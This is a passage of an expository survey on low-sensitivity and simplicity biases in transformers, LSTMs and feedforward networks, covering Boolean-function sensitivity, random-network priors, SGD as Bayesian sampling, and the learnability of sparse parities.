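# Simplicity and low-sensitivity biases in transformers and language models

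## Boolean functions, sensitivity and the networks compared

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all of the strongest AI systems, including the large language models in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But small transformers trained from scratch often fail to learn how to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, a task that takes a few lines of code. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) contrast them with recurrent networks, an older design that reads the string one symbol at a time and learns the task easily.

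Changing any single symbol changes the answer to the odd-or-even question. Researchers call functions like this sensitive, and transformers tend to have trouble with them. They do better when the answer depends on a few symbols or on a rough count. This preference for low sensitivity is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of a learning system to learn a simple rule rather than a complicated one when both fit its training data. Studying this preference requires an exact measure of sensitivity, which comes from the mathematics of Boolean functions.

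### Functions on bit strings

A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* gives examples from several fields, including the intended behavior of a circuit with n inputs and a rule that turns n votes into the winner of a two-candidate election. A function can assign either output to each of the 2^n strings of length n, so there are 2^(2^n) functions on n bits. There are 256 functions on 3 bits, and the number on 20 bits has more than 300,000 digits.

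A few of these functions recur throughout the research. PARITY returns 1 if the number of ones in the string is odd and 0 if it is even. (Some authors swap the two outputs, which doesn't affect anything below.) MAJORITY returns 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. FIRST returns the first bit.

FIRST is the smallest example of a sparse function, which depends on only k of its n bits, with k much smaller than n. Sparse parity is the parity of k fixed positions. A learner sees complete strings with their labels and must work out which k positions matter. Mathematicians call sparse functions "juntas" and functions that copy one bit, like FIRST, "dictators".

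### Sensitivity

Take a function f and an input x, and write x^(i) for the same string with bit i flipped. The sensitivity of f at x is the number of flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x^(i))

The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs:

as(f) = (1/2^n) · Σ s(f, x), summed over all x of length n

The average sensitivity of a Boolean function on n-bit strings lies between 0 and n. Dividing it by n gives the normalized sensitivity, which can be compared across string lengths. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, point out that this is also the probability that flipping a randomly chosen bit of a random string changes the output. It can therefore be estimated with little computation. For strings longer than 10 bits, they sample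 10,000 strings instead of going through all of them.

With three bits the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Input | PARITY | Sensitivity | MAJORITY | Sensitivity | FIRST | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
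| 110 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 3 | | 1.5 | | 1 |

Flipping any bit changes PARITY, so its sensitivity is 3 on every string. Only flipping the first bit changes FIRST, so its sensitivity is 1 on every string. MAJORITY has sensitivity 0 on 000 and 111, since flipping one bit leaves the other two in the majority. On each of the other six strings, two bits match and flipping either of them changes the output, so the sensitivity is 2. The average for MAJORITY is therefore (2 · 0 + 6 · 2)/8 = 1.5.

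For strings of any length n, PARITY has the maximum average sensitivity, n, and FIRST has an average sensitivity of 1. O'Donnell (2021) gives the average sensitivity of MAJORITY as roughly √(2n/π) for large n, which is about 8 at n = 101. At that length, MAJORITY has nonzero sensitivity only on strings with 50 or 51 ones, about 16 percent of the total, and its sensitivity on each of those is 51. A function that depends on k bits has average sensitivity of at most k, and sparse parity reaches that limit. The parity of 4 bits out of 40 therefore has normalized sensitivity 0.1, compared with 1 for the parity of all 40.

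Because averages can hide this much, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the full sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have 1, and so on up to n. On three bits, the profile of FIRST is (0, 8, 0, 0). The function that returns 1 only when the first two bits are both 1 also has an average sensitivity of 1, but its profile is (2, 4, 2, 0), so two strings have sensitivity 0. Part of the theory of why transformers avoid certain functions depends on whether such strings exist.

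The natural baseline is a function drawn uniformly at random from all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits. Its outputs on two neighboring strings are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each flip changes the output with probability one half, and the expected average sensitivity is n/2. For 20-bit strings, the normalized sensitivity (average sensitivity divided by n) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.00015. A network that mostly produces functions with a normalized sensitivity of, say, 0.2 is therefore far from sampling functions uniformly.

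Networks often output a real number instead of a bit. To measure the sensitivity of such networks, Hahn and Rofin put both bits and outputs on a scale from −1 to 1 and replace the count of changed outputs with a quarter of the sum of squared changes. For Boolean functions, this equals the count.

### Every function as a sum of parities

Average sensitivity also measures something that looks quite different at first, the degree of a polynomial. To see this, write each bit as a number, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, and do the same with the output. The parity of a set S of positions is then the product of the bits in S. O’Donnell shows that every Boolean function is a weighted sum of such products, with exactly one set of weights that works. For MAJORITY on three bits the sum is

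Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The coefficient on a product is the share of inputs where the product agrees with the function, minus the share where it disagrees. The first bit agrees with the majority on six of the eight strings, so its coefficient is 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. The product of all three bits agrees on two of the eight, so its coefficient is 2/8 − 6/8 = −½. For any function with outputs ±1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the squares show how the function's "weight" is spread over subsets of different sizes.

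Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains x_i and leaves the other products alone. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that the flip changes the output works out to the sum of squared coefficients on the subsets that contain i. Adding this up over all n positions counts each subset once for each of its members. So

as(f) = Σ |S| · (coefficient on S)², summed over all subsets S

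where |S| is the number of positions in S. For MAJORITY on three bits, three single-bit subsets contribute ¼ · 1 each and the full set contributes ¼ · 3, which makes 1.5 again. PARITY has all its weight on the full set, giving 3. FIRST has all of it on one single-bit set, giving 1. The random function also comes out as it should. Its squared coefficients are equal in expectation, so its average sensitivity is the average size of a subset, n/2.

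Low average sensitivity thus means that most of the weight sits on small subsets, or equivalently at low degree. At most a fraction ε of the weight can lie on subsets larger than as(f)/ε. For example, a function with average sensitivity 2 has no more than a tenth of its weight on products of more than 20 bits, however long the string. The converse does not hold in any simple form, and O'Donnell gives MAJORITY as a counterexample. All but one percent of its weight lies below a fixed degree that does not grow with n, while its average sensitivity grows with √n. Experiments that report a bias toward low degree and those that report a bias toward low sensitivity are therefore measuring closely related but not equivalent properties.

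### Three kinds of network

A feedforward network receives all n bits at once as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces the answer. Each input position has its own weights, so a network built for 20 bits cannot take a 21st. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, recall that a large enough feedforward network can compute any Boolean function, although the size of the obvious construction grows exponentially with n.

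A recurrent network reads the string one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates with the same weights at every step. Most of the comparisons use the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. At each step, an LSTM also computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result is passed on. This design suits PARITY very well because the task needs only one bit of state, which starts at 0 and switches whenever the next symbol is a 1.

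A transformer has no such running state. It holds a list of numbers for every position in the string and updates all of them in parallel, layer by layer. The starting list at position i is the sum of a vector for the symbol and a vector for the position:

y_i = e(x_i) + p_i

The position vectors are necessary because the next operation, attention, is otherwise indifferent to order. Without them, a transformer in which every position has access to every other could not tell the first bit from the last. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

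score(i, j) = (K y_j) · (Q y_i)
w(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))
c_i = Σ_j w(i, j) · V y_j

K, Q and V are learned matrices. A layer usually runs several such "heads" in parallel, adds their results to y_i and applies a small feedforward network to each position separately. Many of the Boolean experiments use an encoder, in which each position can draw information from the whole string, whereas most language models limit each position to itself and earlier ones. In both, the answer comes from the vector at one position, often a special symbol at the end.

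The averaging step explains much of why PARITY is harder for transformers than MAJORITY. If all weights are equal, the average is the share of ones in the string. MAJORITY only requires comparing that share with one half, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues show how a single layer with a single head can do it. For PARITY, a 100-bit string with 50 ones (a share of 0.50) and one with 51 ones (0.51) need opposite answers. Flipping one bit in a string of length n moves the average by 1/n, so the difference that the later layers have to detect shrinks as the string grows.

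Layer normalization can enlarge such differences. It rescales the vector v at a position by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / √(variance(v) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the entries of v are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the division magnifies small differences by a factor called the layer-norm blowup. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, the blowup in one layer is at most about 316. With ε = 0, which theorists often study, it has no upper limit.

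### What a network can compute and what it learns

Training starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list ways this can fail. The network may be so large that it fits the examples without learning the rule. The loss may vary so unevenly across parameter settings that small steps never reach a good setting, or no good setting may exist.

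Only the last of these is a matter of expressivity, which concerns which functions some setting of the parameters computes. Learnability concerns which functions training finds in practice. Kövér and colleagues treat PARITY as the standard example of the gap between the two, since transformers can represent it and still fail to learn it. Hahn and Rofin argue that expressivity results mispredict learnability in both directions. Several formal models of what transformers can compute include PARITY. Other results, for transformers without layer normalization, limit the effect that flipping one bit has at any other position to the order of 1/n, which would make even FIRST look hard, but transformers learn FIRST well at the lengths that researchers have tried.

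Expressivity also doesn't determine which of many suitable functions a network will learn. Suppose the training set has 1,000 different strings out of the 1,048,576 of length 20. Then 2^1,047,576 Boolean functions fit it, and for each string outside the training set, some of them output 0 and others output 1. The network's outputs on those strings depend on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

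### Two meanings of "simple"

Researchers describe the bias of neural networks as a preference for simple functions, where "simple" means either low sensitivity or a short description. Kolmogorov complexity measures description length as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For a Boolean function with n input bits, the string is the list of its 2^n outputs. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as how well the list compresses. This is one reason Bhattamishra and colleagues chose to work with sensitivity.

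The two notions overlap. In *Smooth Boolean functions are easy*, Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved that if a function has sensitivity of at most s at every input, its outputs on strings with at most 2s ones determine all its other outputs. A string with more than 2s ones has at least 2s + 1 neighbors with one fewer 1. It must have the same output as most of any 2s + 1 of them, because otherwise at least s + 1 single-bit flips would change its output. Repeating this step for strings with progressively more ones determines the whole function. For n = 20 and s = 2, 6,196 outputs determine all 1,048,576.

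The theorem, however, is about maximum sensitivity, while most experiments on networks report the average. Low average sensitivity does not guarantee a short description. Suppose a function returns 1 on about 26,000 of the 20-bit strings, one in forty, and 0 on the rest. Its average sensitivity is at most 1, no higher than that of FIRST, whichever strings are chosen. But there are so many ways to choose them that most such functions take about 177,000 bits to specify.

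PARITY is the clearest example of a function that is simple but highly sensitive. A program of one or two lines computes it for inputs of any length, and no Boolean function is more sensitive. A learner that favors short programs should therefore find it early, while one that favors low sensitivity should try almost every other function first.

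## Random and randomly labelled functions: transformers against LSTMs

By 2022 transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language processing, but LSTMs had matched or beaten them in almost every published comparison on artificial languages with exact rules. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers make up for this with a stronger preference for simple functions. Their paper, which appeared in 2022 and at the ACL conference in 2023, raised the question of whether transformers favor low sensitivity more than recurrent networks do. Its first experiment uses untrained networks and its second uses random labels, so neither has a rule for the networks to learn.

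### Untrained networks

Even without training, a network with random weights computes a Boolean function. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the normalized sensitivity of these functions, mostly on 20-bit strings, for transformer encoders and recurrent networks (mainly LSTMs). They sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration.

The result depends heavily on the size of the random weights. Two of the sampling schemes give large weights, either uniform between −10 and 10 or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. The other two are the Xavier schemes, which use smaller weights for wider layers and are commonly used to initialize networks before training. With 256 units per layer, Xavier normal weights have a standard deviation of 1/16, so they are typically 160 times smaller than those from the first Gaussian scheme.

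With large weights, the transformers cluster at very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs have much higher values, though still below the 0.5 of a typical random function. With Xavier weights, the LSTMs also have low sensitivity, so the gap is much narrower, but the transformers' sensitivity is still lower.

When weights are drawn from a uniform distribution, deeper networks of both kinds are more sensitive, but even 12-layer transformers are much more biased toward low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks. Transformers become less sensitive as they get wider and as the strings get longer. LSTMs show no comparable drop and remain highly sensitive on strings of up to 200 bits.

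The appendix of the paper also reports a search for PARITY on 5-bit strings. There are about 4.3 billion Boolean functions on 5 bits, so a uniform draw would almost never produce PARITY. Among 10 million small LSTMs with uniform weights, about one in 30,000 computed it, which is roughly 140,000 times the uniform rate. None of the 10 million transformers did, but this is only weak evidence that they compute PARITY at less than the uniform rate, since 10 million uniform draws from the functions themselves would most likely miss it too. The search does show that PARITY is unusually common among random LSTMs, which may help explain why they learn it so easily.

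Bhattamishra and colleagues tentatively explain why the random transformers have low sensitivity. Their attention weights behaved much like those of "hard-attention" transformers, which attend to single positions instead of averaging over many. Theorists had already shown that hard-attention transformers can compute only a restricted class of functions, all with low average sensitivity. This explanation fits the large-weight schemes best, because large attention scores put nearly all the attention on one position.

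Some of the low sensitivity may also come from networks that give the same answer on almost every string. Such a network must have low sensitivity, because its normalized sensitivity is at most twice the share of the rarer answer. On 7-bit strings, the same team found that sensitivity was correlated with how evenly the outputs split between 0 and 1. An average close to zero can therefore come from a network that computes a simple rule or from one whose output is nearly constant.

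Kövér and colleagues repeated the sampling in 2026 with transformers alone, on 100-bit strings. They drew 500 networks under each of four schemes. Two were Xavier schemes, and the other two used large weights, though milder than the originals (uniform between −1 and 1, and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1). Under all four, the vast majority of strings had zero or near-zero sensitivity. The finding for transformers thus does not depend on extreme weights. The replication did not test the comparison with recurrent networks.

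### Fitting random labels

Untrained networks are interesting mainly for what they suggest about trained ones. For the second experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues drew 1,000 random 40-bit strings, labelled each by coin flip, and trained transformers and LSTMs with similar numbers of parameters until they made no errors on the training set. All the networks started from Xavier normal weights.

The training data in this design barely constrain sensitivity. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40, and the chance that at least one pair among the 1,000 training strings differs in exactly one bit is about 1 in 55,000, so the data contain practically no direct information about how flipping one bit should change the label. A function that returns 1 only on the 500 or so training strings labelled 1 fits perfectly and has a sensitivity of almost zero. Another function could match PARITY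 everywhere except on the training strings whose labels differ from PARITY, and it would fit just as well with a sensitivity of almost 1.

Transformers and LSTMs both began with functions of low sensitivity and moved to more sensitive ones during training, but the transformers ended at much lower sensitivity. The training curves cover 20 datasets, with 100 runs for each architecture. In a comparison of the final networks on 15 datasets, with 100 trained models per dataset, the transformers were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs.

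This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, because the networks started from realistic weights and all of them fitted their data. However, the result did not carry over to two collections of movie reviews, where the task was to tell positive from negative. Both architectures again became more sensitive during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

Kövér and colleagues also trained transformers on random 40-bit strings, using 10,000 strings instead of 1,000, and again found a bias toward low sensitivity. Some settings produced networks that could not learn the labels and whose sensitivity clustered around zero. A network that ignores its inputs also has low sensitivity, so readers need to consider training accuracy when interpreting these results.

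A second recent comparison changes the data in a different way. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that LSTMs generally fail to learn Boolean functions from noisy inputs, while transformers succeed on some functions and fail on others. It attributes the transformers' failures to their low-sensitivity bias, so the same preference that helps them on one task can hurt them on another. (In the third experiment of the 2022 paper, where the noise was in the labels and the functions depended on a few bits, the bias appeared alongside better learning.)

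### From random networks to trained ones

The two experiments are connected by an argument from probability. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. This is the prior, the distribution over functions before any data come in. Now suppose that someone draws random networks and throws away every one that makes an error on the training set S. By Bayes' rule, the functions that remain have probabilities

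P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. This distribution is the posterior. Since P(S) is the same for every f, the odds between two fitting functions do not change. If one was a thousand times as likely as the other before the data, it is a thousand times as likely afterwards. A prior concentrated on low-sensitivity functions therefore favors the less sensitive of the functions that fit.

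Nobody trains networks this way, because for 1,000 random labels the search would practically never end. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, or a variant such as Adam. The argument applies to trained networks only if SGD finds each function about as often as random search would.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) had earlier made this argument for feedforward networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They studied a small network with 7 input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, functions on 7 bits. They sampled up to 10 billion weight settings and counted how often each function came up. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws.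 All the frequent functions were simple, as measured by how well their outputs compress. A function's probability also correlated with two measures related to sensitivity.

Valle Pérez and colleagues explained the pattern with a general bound from information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f and a and b are constants. Each additional unit of complexity lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by a fixed factor. To apply the bound to trained networks, they assumed that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error nearly uniformly.

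Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, they used SGD to train a million feedforward networks to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 images of handwriting. They identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 different functions, and counted how often each function appeared. For the posterior, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers.

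The two distributions agreed closely. A few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability in both, and the probabilities of individual functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. The distributions also correlated for convolutional networks on images of clothing and for an LSTM on movie reviews, but none of the networks tested was a transformer. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main source of the bias and that the choice of optimizer and its settings has a second-order effect.

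Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that an approximation based on infinite width does not apply to practical networks. They sampled finite networks instead, keeping only those with no training errors. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, these random networks classified 82.8 percent of test images correctly. Networks trained with SGD from standard starting weights reached 96.3 percent. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the two methods perform alike. Peleg and Hein attributed this to starting weights so large that training nearly stopped once the network fitted the data. With those weights, SGD reached only 83.6 percent.

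They also varied the size of the networks. Extra width improved the networks trained with SGD but did little for the random ones, so they credit SGD with that gain. Extra depth had a similar, generally harmful effect on both kinds, which they attribute to the architecture. Their method only works with very small training sets, because the number of networks they must sample grows exponentially with the number of examples. SGD may help a lot with 16 training images but much less with 10,000, because the larger set leaves fewer possible solutions.

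Researchers disagree more about what causes the low-sensitivity bias than about whether it exists. Peleg and Hein found that SGD favors functions whose decision boundary lies far from the training examples. Small changes to those examples then don't change the output, which would itself tend to lower sensitivity. The random-label experiment measured the sensitivity of trained networks directly, so its result holds whatever the cause.

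A more serious difficulty is that the prior that matters for trained networks is the one at their actual starting weights. With Xavier weights, untrained transformers and LSTMs are fairly similar, but they differ greatly after training on random labels. One possible reason is that the labels rule out nearly all the common functions, so the outcome depends on very rare ones that a sample of 1,000 networks cannot show. Another is that training itself affects the two architectures differently. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude only that SGD "could be biased" toward low sensitivity in transformers.

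The best evidence that the prior affects what networks learn comes from an experiment that changed the prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, used 10-layer feedforward networks with tanh as the activation function, the fixed nonlinear step in each layer. In these networks, the preference for simple functions weakens as the random starting weights get larger. The team trained networks with small and with large starting weights on 64 of the 128 possible 7-bit strings and tested them on the other 64. The networks with large starting weights made significantly more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did poorly when it was very complex.

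At the largest weights, where the preference for simplicity was weaker, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so the network produced mostly complex ones. At the smallest weights, the preference was strong enough to cancel this growth, and simple and complex functions appeared about equally often. The same reasoning applies to sensitivity, since functions with a normalized sensitivity near 0.5 vastly outnumber all others.

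Mingard and colleagues also multiplied the prior by a term for how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and the product predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found. One weakness of their experiment as a test of the argument is that larger weights changed both the prior and the starting point of training, so a network might learn a complex function simply because it began near one.

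### Which components produce the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, argue that a bias toward simple functions is not a general property of neural networks. They sampled feedforward networks with random weights, mostly with two continuous inputs, and plotted the outputs as grayscale images, which are smooth for simple functions and look like noise for complex ones. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the image, the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses.

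The complexity of the functions depended on the network's components. With ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, virtually all the networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth, while multiplying activations with one another raised it. The team also built a network out of sine waves with no preference for low frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data.

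These differences carried over to trained networks. One task was to add up a list of whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M fell in the lower half of its range. Like PARITY, this task becomes harder for a network that prefers smooth functions as M gets smaller. ReLU networks solved it with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the activations.

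Teney and colleagues also addressed the starting-point problem by training from weights that already encoded a complex function, in an architecture that favors simple ones. The trained network did not end up with a complex solution. They think the architecture shapes both the untrained and the trained network, and that the untrained network's bias does not cause the trained network's. They do not rule out further biases from gradient descent.

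Their components also suggest a reason for the gap between transformers and LSTMs, although they did not test LSTMs.

| Component | Effect on complexity in random feedforward networks | Standard transformer | Standard LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or similar activation | Lowers it | Yes | No |
| Layer normalization | Lowers it | Yes | No |
| Residual connections | Lower it | Yes | Partly, through the state it carries forward |
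| Tanh activation | Raises it with depth and large weights | No | Yes |
| Multiplication of activations | Raises it | Yes, in attention | Yes, in the gates |

An LSTM also applies its update once per symbol, so on a 20-bit string it resembles a 20-layer network with tanh activations. If the feedforward results carry over, large weights should make LSTMs much more sensitive and affect transformers less. Bhattamishra and colleagues found this when they compared large weights with Xavier weights. The match is not perfect, since width lowered sensitivity in the transformers but made no difference to complexity in the feedforward networks. A direct test would add layer normalization to an LSTM, or remove it from a transformer, and measure sensitivity again at several weight sizes.

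Teney and colleagues tested one text-generating transformer, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They gave untrained copies of the model one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had each copy generate 100 more. Over 1,000 such sequences, the output was more repetitive than random text would be. Replacing the model's standard activation function with ReLU made the output even simpler, while tanh or sine made it more complex. This extends the component account to transformers that generate text, but the experiment measured how compressible the output is, not how the output responds to a change in the input.

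## Learning functions that depend on a few inputs

A bias toward low sensitivity should help a network most when the function it is learning depends on few inputs, because a function that depends on only k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k. Transformers learn many such functions, including some that LSTMs fail on completely. Attention may be part of the reason, since it can put nearly all its weight on a few positions.

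### How attention selects positions

Suppose the answer depends on k of the n positions in a string. A single attention head can isolate them by giving each relevant position a score of C and every other position a score of 0. Each relevant position then receives the weight

w = e^C / (k · e^C + n − k)

As C grows, this weight approaches 1/k and the rest of the string contributes almost nothing to the average. With k = 3 and n = 1,000, a score of 10.4 leaves one percent of the weight on the other 997 positions. The score needed to keep it at one percent grows with the logarithm of n, reaching 17.3 at n = 1,000,000. The position vectors make this selection possible if they are nearly at right angles to one another, because one query can then match k of them and almost none of the others.

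The head then outputs the average of the selected bits, which depends only on how many of them are ones. The small feedforward network in the same layer can compute their parity or majority from that average. Other functions, such as "copy the first bit unless the second is 1", also depend on which bits are ones. For these, the head can weight the bits unequally, for instance in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so that each of the 2^k patterns produces a different weighted average.

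Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, use the term "sparse variable creation" for a layer creating a new variable that depends on only k of its n inputs, which later layers can use like any other input. They proved that one transformer layer can represent any k-sparse Boolean function exactly, with weight-matrix norms (a measure of how large the weights are) at most exponential in k, or 2^O(k). If the function depends only on how many of the k relevant bits are ones, norms polynomial in k are enough. This is probably because attention's average over the relevant bits can take 2^k values in the general case but only k + 1 when just the number of ones matters, and the feedforward network needs larger weights to distinguish values that are closer together.

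### How many examples are enough

The main theorem limits how much such a layer can overfit. Edelman and colleagues showed that with 99 percent probability over the choice of m training examples, every network in the class satisfies

|error on the training set − error on new data| ≤ Õ(√(poly(B) · log n / m))

Here B bounds the norms of the attention and feedforward weight matrices, poly(B) is a polynomial in B, and Õ omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The input vectors must have bounded length but can otherwise follow any distribution. The first draft, in 2021, had an extra factor for the number of entries in each position's vector, which the final version removed.

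To keep the gap below ε, a learner therefore needs about poly(B) · log n / ε² examples. For k-sparse functions, B is at most exponential in k, so the number of examples can grow quickly with k but grows very slowly with n. Going from 1,000 positions to 1,000,000 only doubles log n. (The attention scores must also grow with log n, as above, which adds further logarithmic factors but no power of n.)

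For any learner, the number of examples needed grows at least logarithmically with the number of input positions. There are about 166 million ways to choose 3 positions out of 1,000, so identifying the right three takes at least 27.3 bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit. With 1,000,000 positions, it takes at least 57.2 bits.

The proof works by counting functions. If a class contained only N functions, the gap would be at most about √(log N / m). A transformer layer has infinitely many weight settings, but many of them give almost the same outputs on the training strings. Edelman and colleagues therefore look for a finite list of networks such that every network in the class is within ε of one on the list, on every training string. The size of the shortest such list is called the covering number, and its logarithm replaces log N in the bound.

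The argument first covers the attention scores. Each score is a linear function of the vector at one position, and the m training strings contain m · n such vectors. For linear functions with bounded norms, the logarithm of the covering number grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, so this step contributes log(m · n). The softmax then turns the scores into weights. If every score is off by at most δ, the weights change by at most 2δ in total, however many positions there are. The weights average vectors of bounded norm, so the average changes by at most a constant times δ. A similar list covers the remaining matrices, and the bounded norms keep the feedforward network from magnifying the errors too much. The length of the string therefore enters only through the logarithm in the first step, whereas it would enter as a power if the errors at individual positions added up.

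Edelman and colleagues tested the prediction by training a transformer layer on random bit strings of several lengths, with the AND of three hidden bits as the target. The number of examples the layer needed to avoid overfitting was consistent with logarithmic growth in string length. In a separate experiment, transformer layers learned the parity of three hidden bits.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of examples transformers need, but it doesn't cover LSTMs, so it does not show that transformers need fewer examples than other networks. Linear models with a bounded sum of absolute weights have long had bounds with the same logarithm. The theorem also assumes that the norms are bounded, but real training may not keep the weights small. Most importantly, it guarantees that a trained network will do well on new data if it fits the training set with small weights, but gradient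 descent may never find such a network.

### The search for the relevant bits

The AND of three bits is fairly easy to find because each relevant bit helps predict the label on its own. When a relevant bit is 1, the label is 1 a quarter of the time, and when it is 0, the label is never 1. An irrelevant bit makes no difference. In sparse parity, even k − 1 of the k relevant bits together don't help predict the label, so a learner cannot find the bits one at a time.

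If a label is the parity of 4 bits in a 40-bit string, there are 91,390 possible choices of the four positions. A wrong choice predicts the label of a random string correctly half the time. After 30 correctly labeled examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is less than one in 10,000. With a tenth of the labels flipped, about 75 examples are enough to identify the right choice with 99 percent probability. The problem therefore requires few examples, but the search takes a lot of computation, because the number of ways to choose k bits out of n grows roughly as n^k for small k. For 5 bits out of 100, it is about 75 million.

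If all the labels are correct, a computer can avoid the search by treating each example as a linear equation and solving the system, which takes slightly more than n examples. Gradient descent instead uses averages over the data. In 1998 Michael Kearns proved a limit for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of limited precision. Different parities are uncorrelated, and the squared correlations of any bounded function with all of them add up to at most 1. An average accurate to within 0.1 can therefore pick out at most 100 parities, so checking 75 million candidates could take 750,000 averages. A gradient contains one average for every parameter, so a wide network can check many candidates in a step, but the total number of averages needed still grows with n^k.

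Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of neural network come close to this limit. On small instances, the networks learned sparse parities in about n^O(k) steps, and accuracy stayed at chance for a long time before jumping suddenly. Their analysis shows that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies the difference, although the loss and the error rate don't change until late. This rules out random search for the right subset as the explanation, even though it would take a similar number of steps.

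Whether the problem is still hard in late 2026 depends on which algorithms are allowed. Kearns's limit is a theorem, so no new algorithm can overturn it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (September 2026) restates that gradient descent cannot learn the class of all parities in polynomially many steps. It also shows that the difficulty need not come from local minima. In a tree-shaped network that can represent parity, a path of decreasing loss leads out of a half-learned solution, but the path is so flat at first that following it may be very hard.

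Sparse parity with noisy labels is conjectured, but not proved, to be hard for all algorithms. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm, from 2015, takes n^(ck) steps for a constant c below 1. That is faster than checking every subset, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k. In April 2026, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) still described the general problem, in which any number of bits may matter, as widely conjectured to be hard. Such conjectures can be overturned, and in November 2026 NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported an attack on lattice-based encryption, whose security rests on a related problem of learning from noisy equations. That attack concerns lattices and does not settle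 the question for parities.

### Sparse functions with noisy labels

In their third experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether transformers and LSTMs find sparse functions in practice. For the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40, they used 30,000 training strings and 10,000 validation strings, drew five datasets and tuned both architectures extensively. They ran the same test with the parity of all 40 bits.

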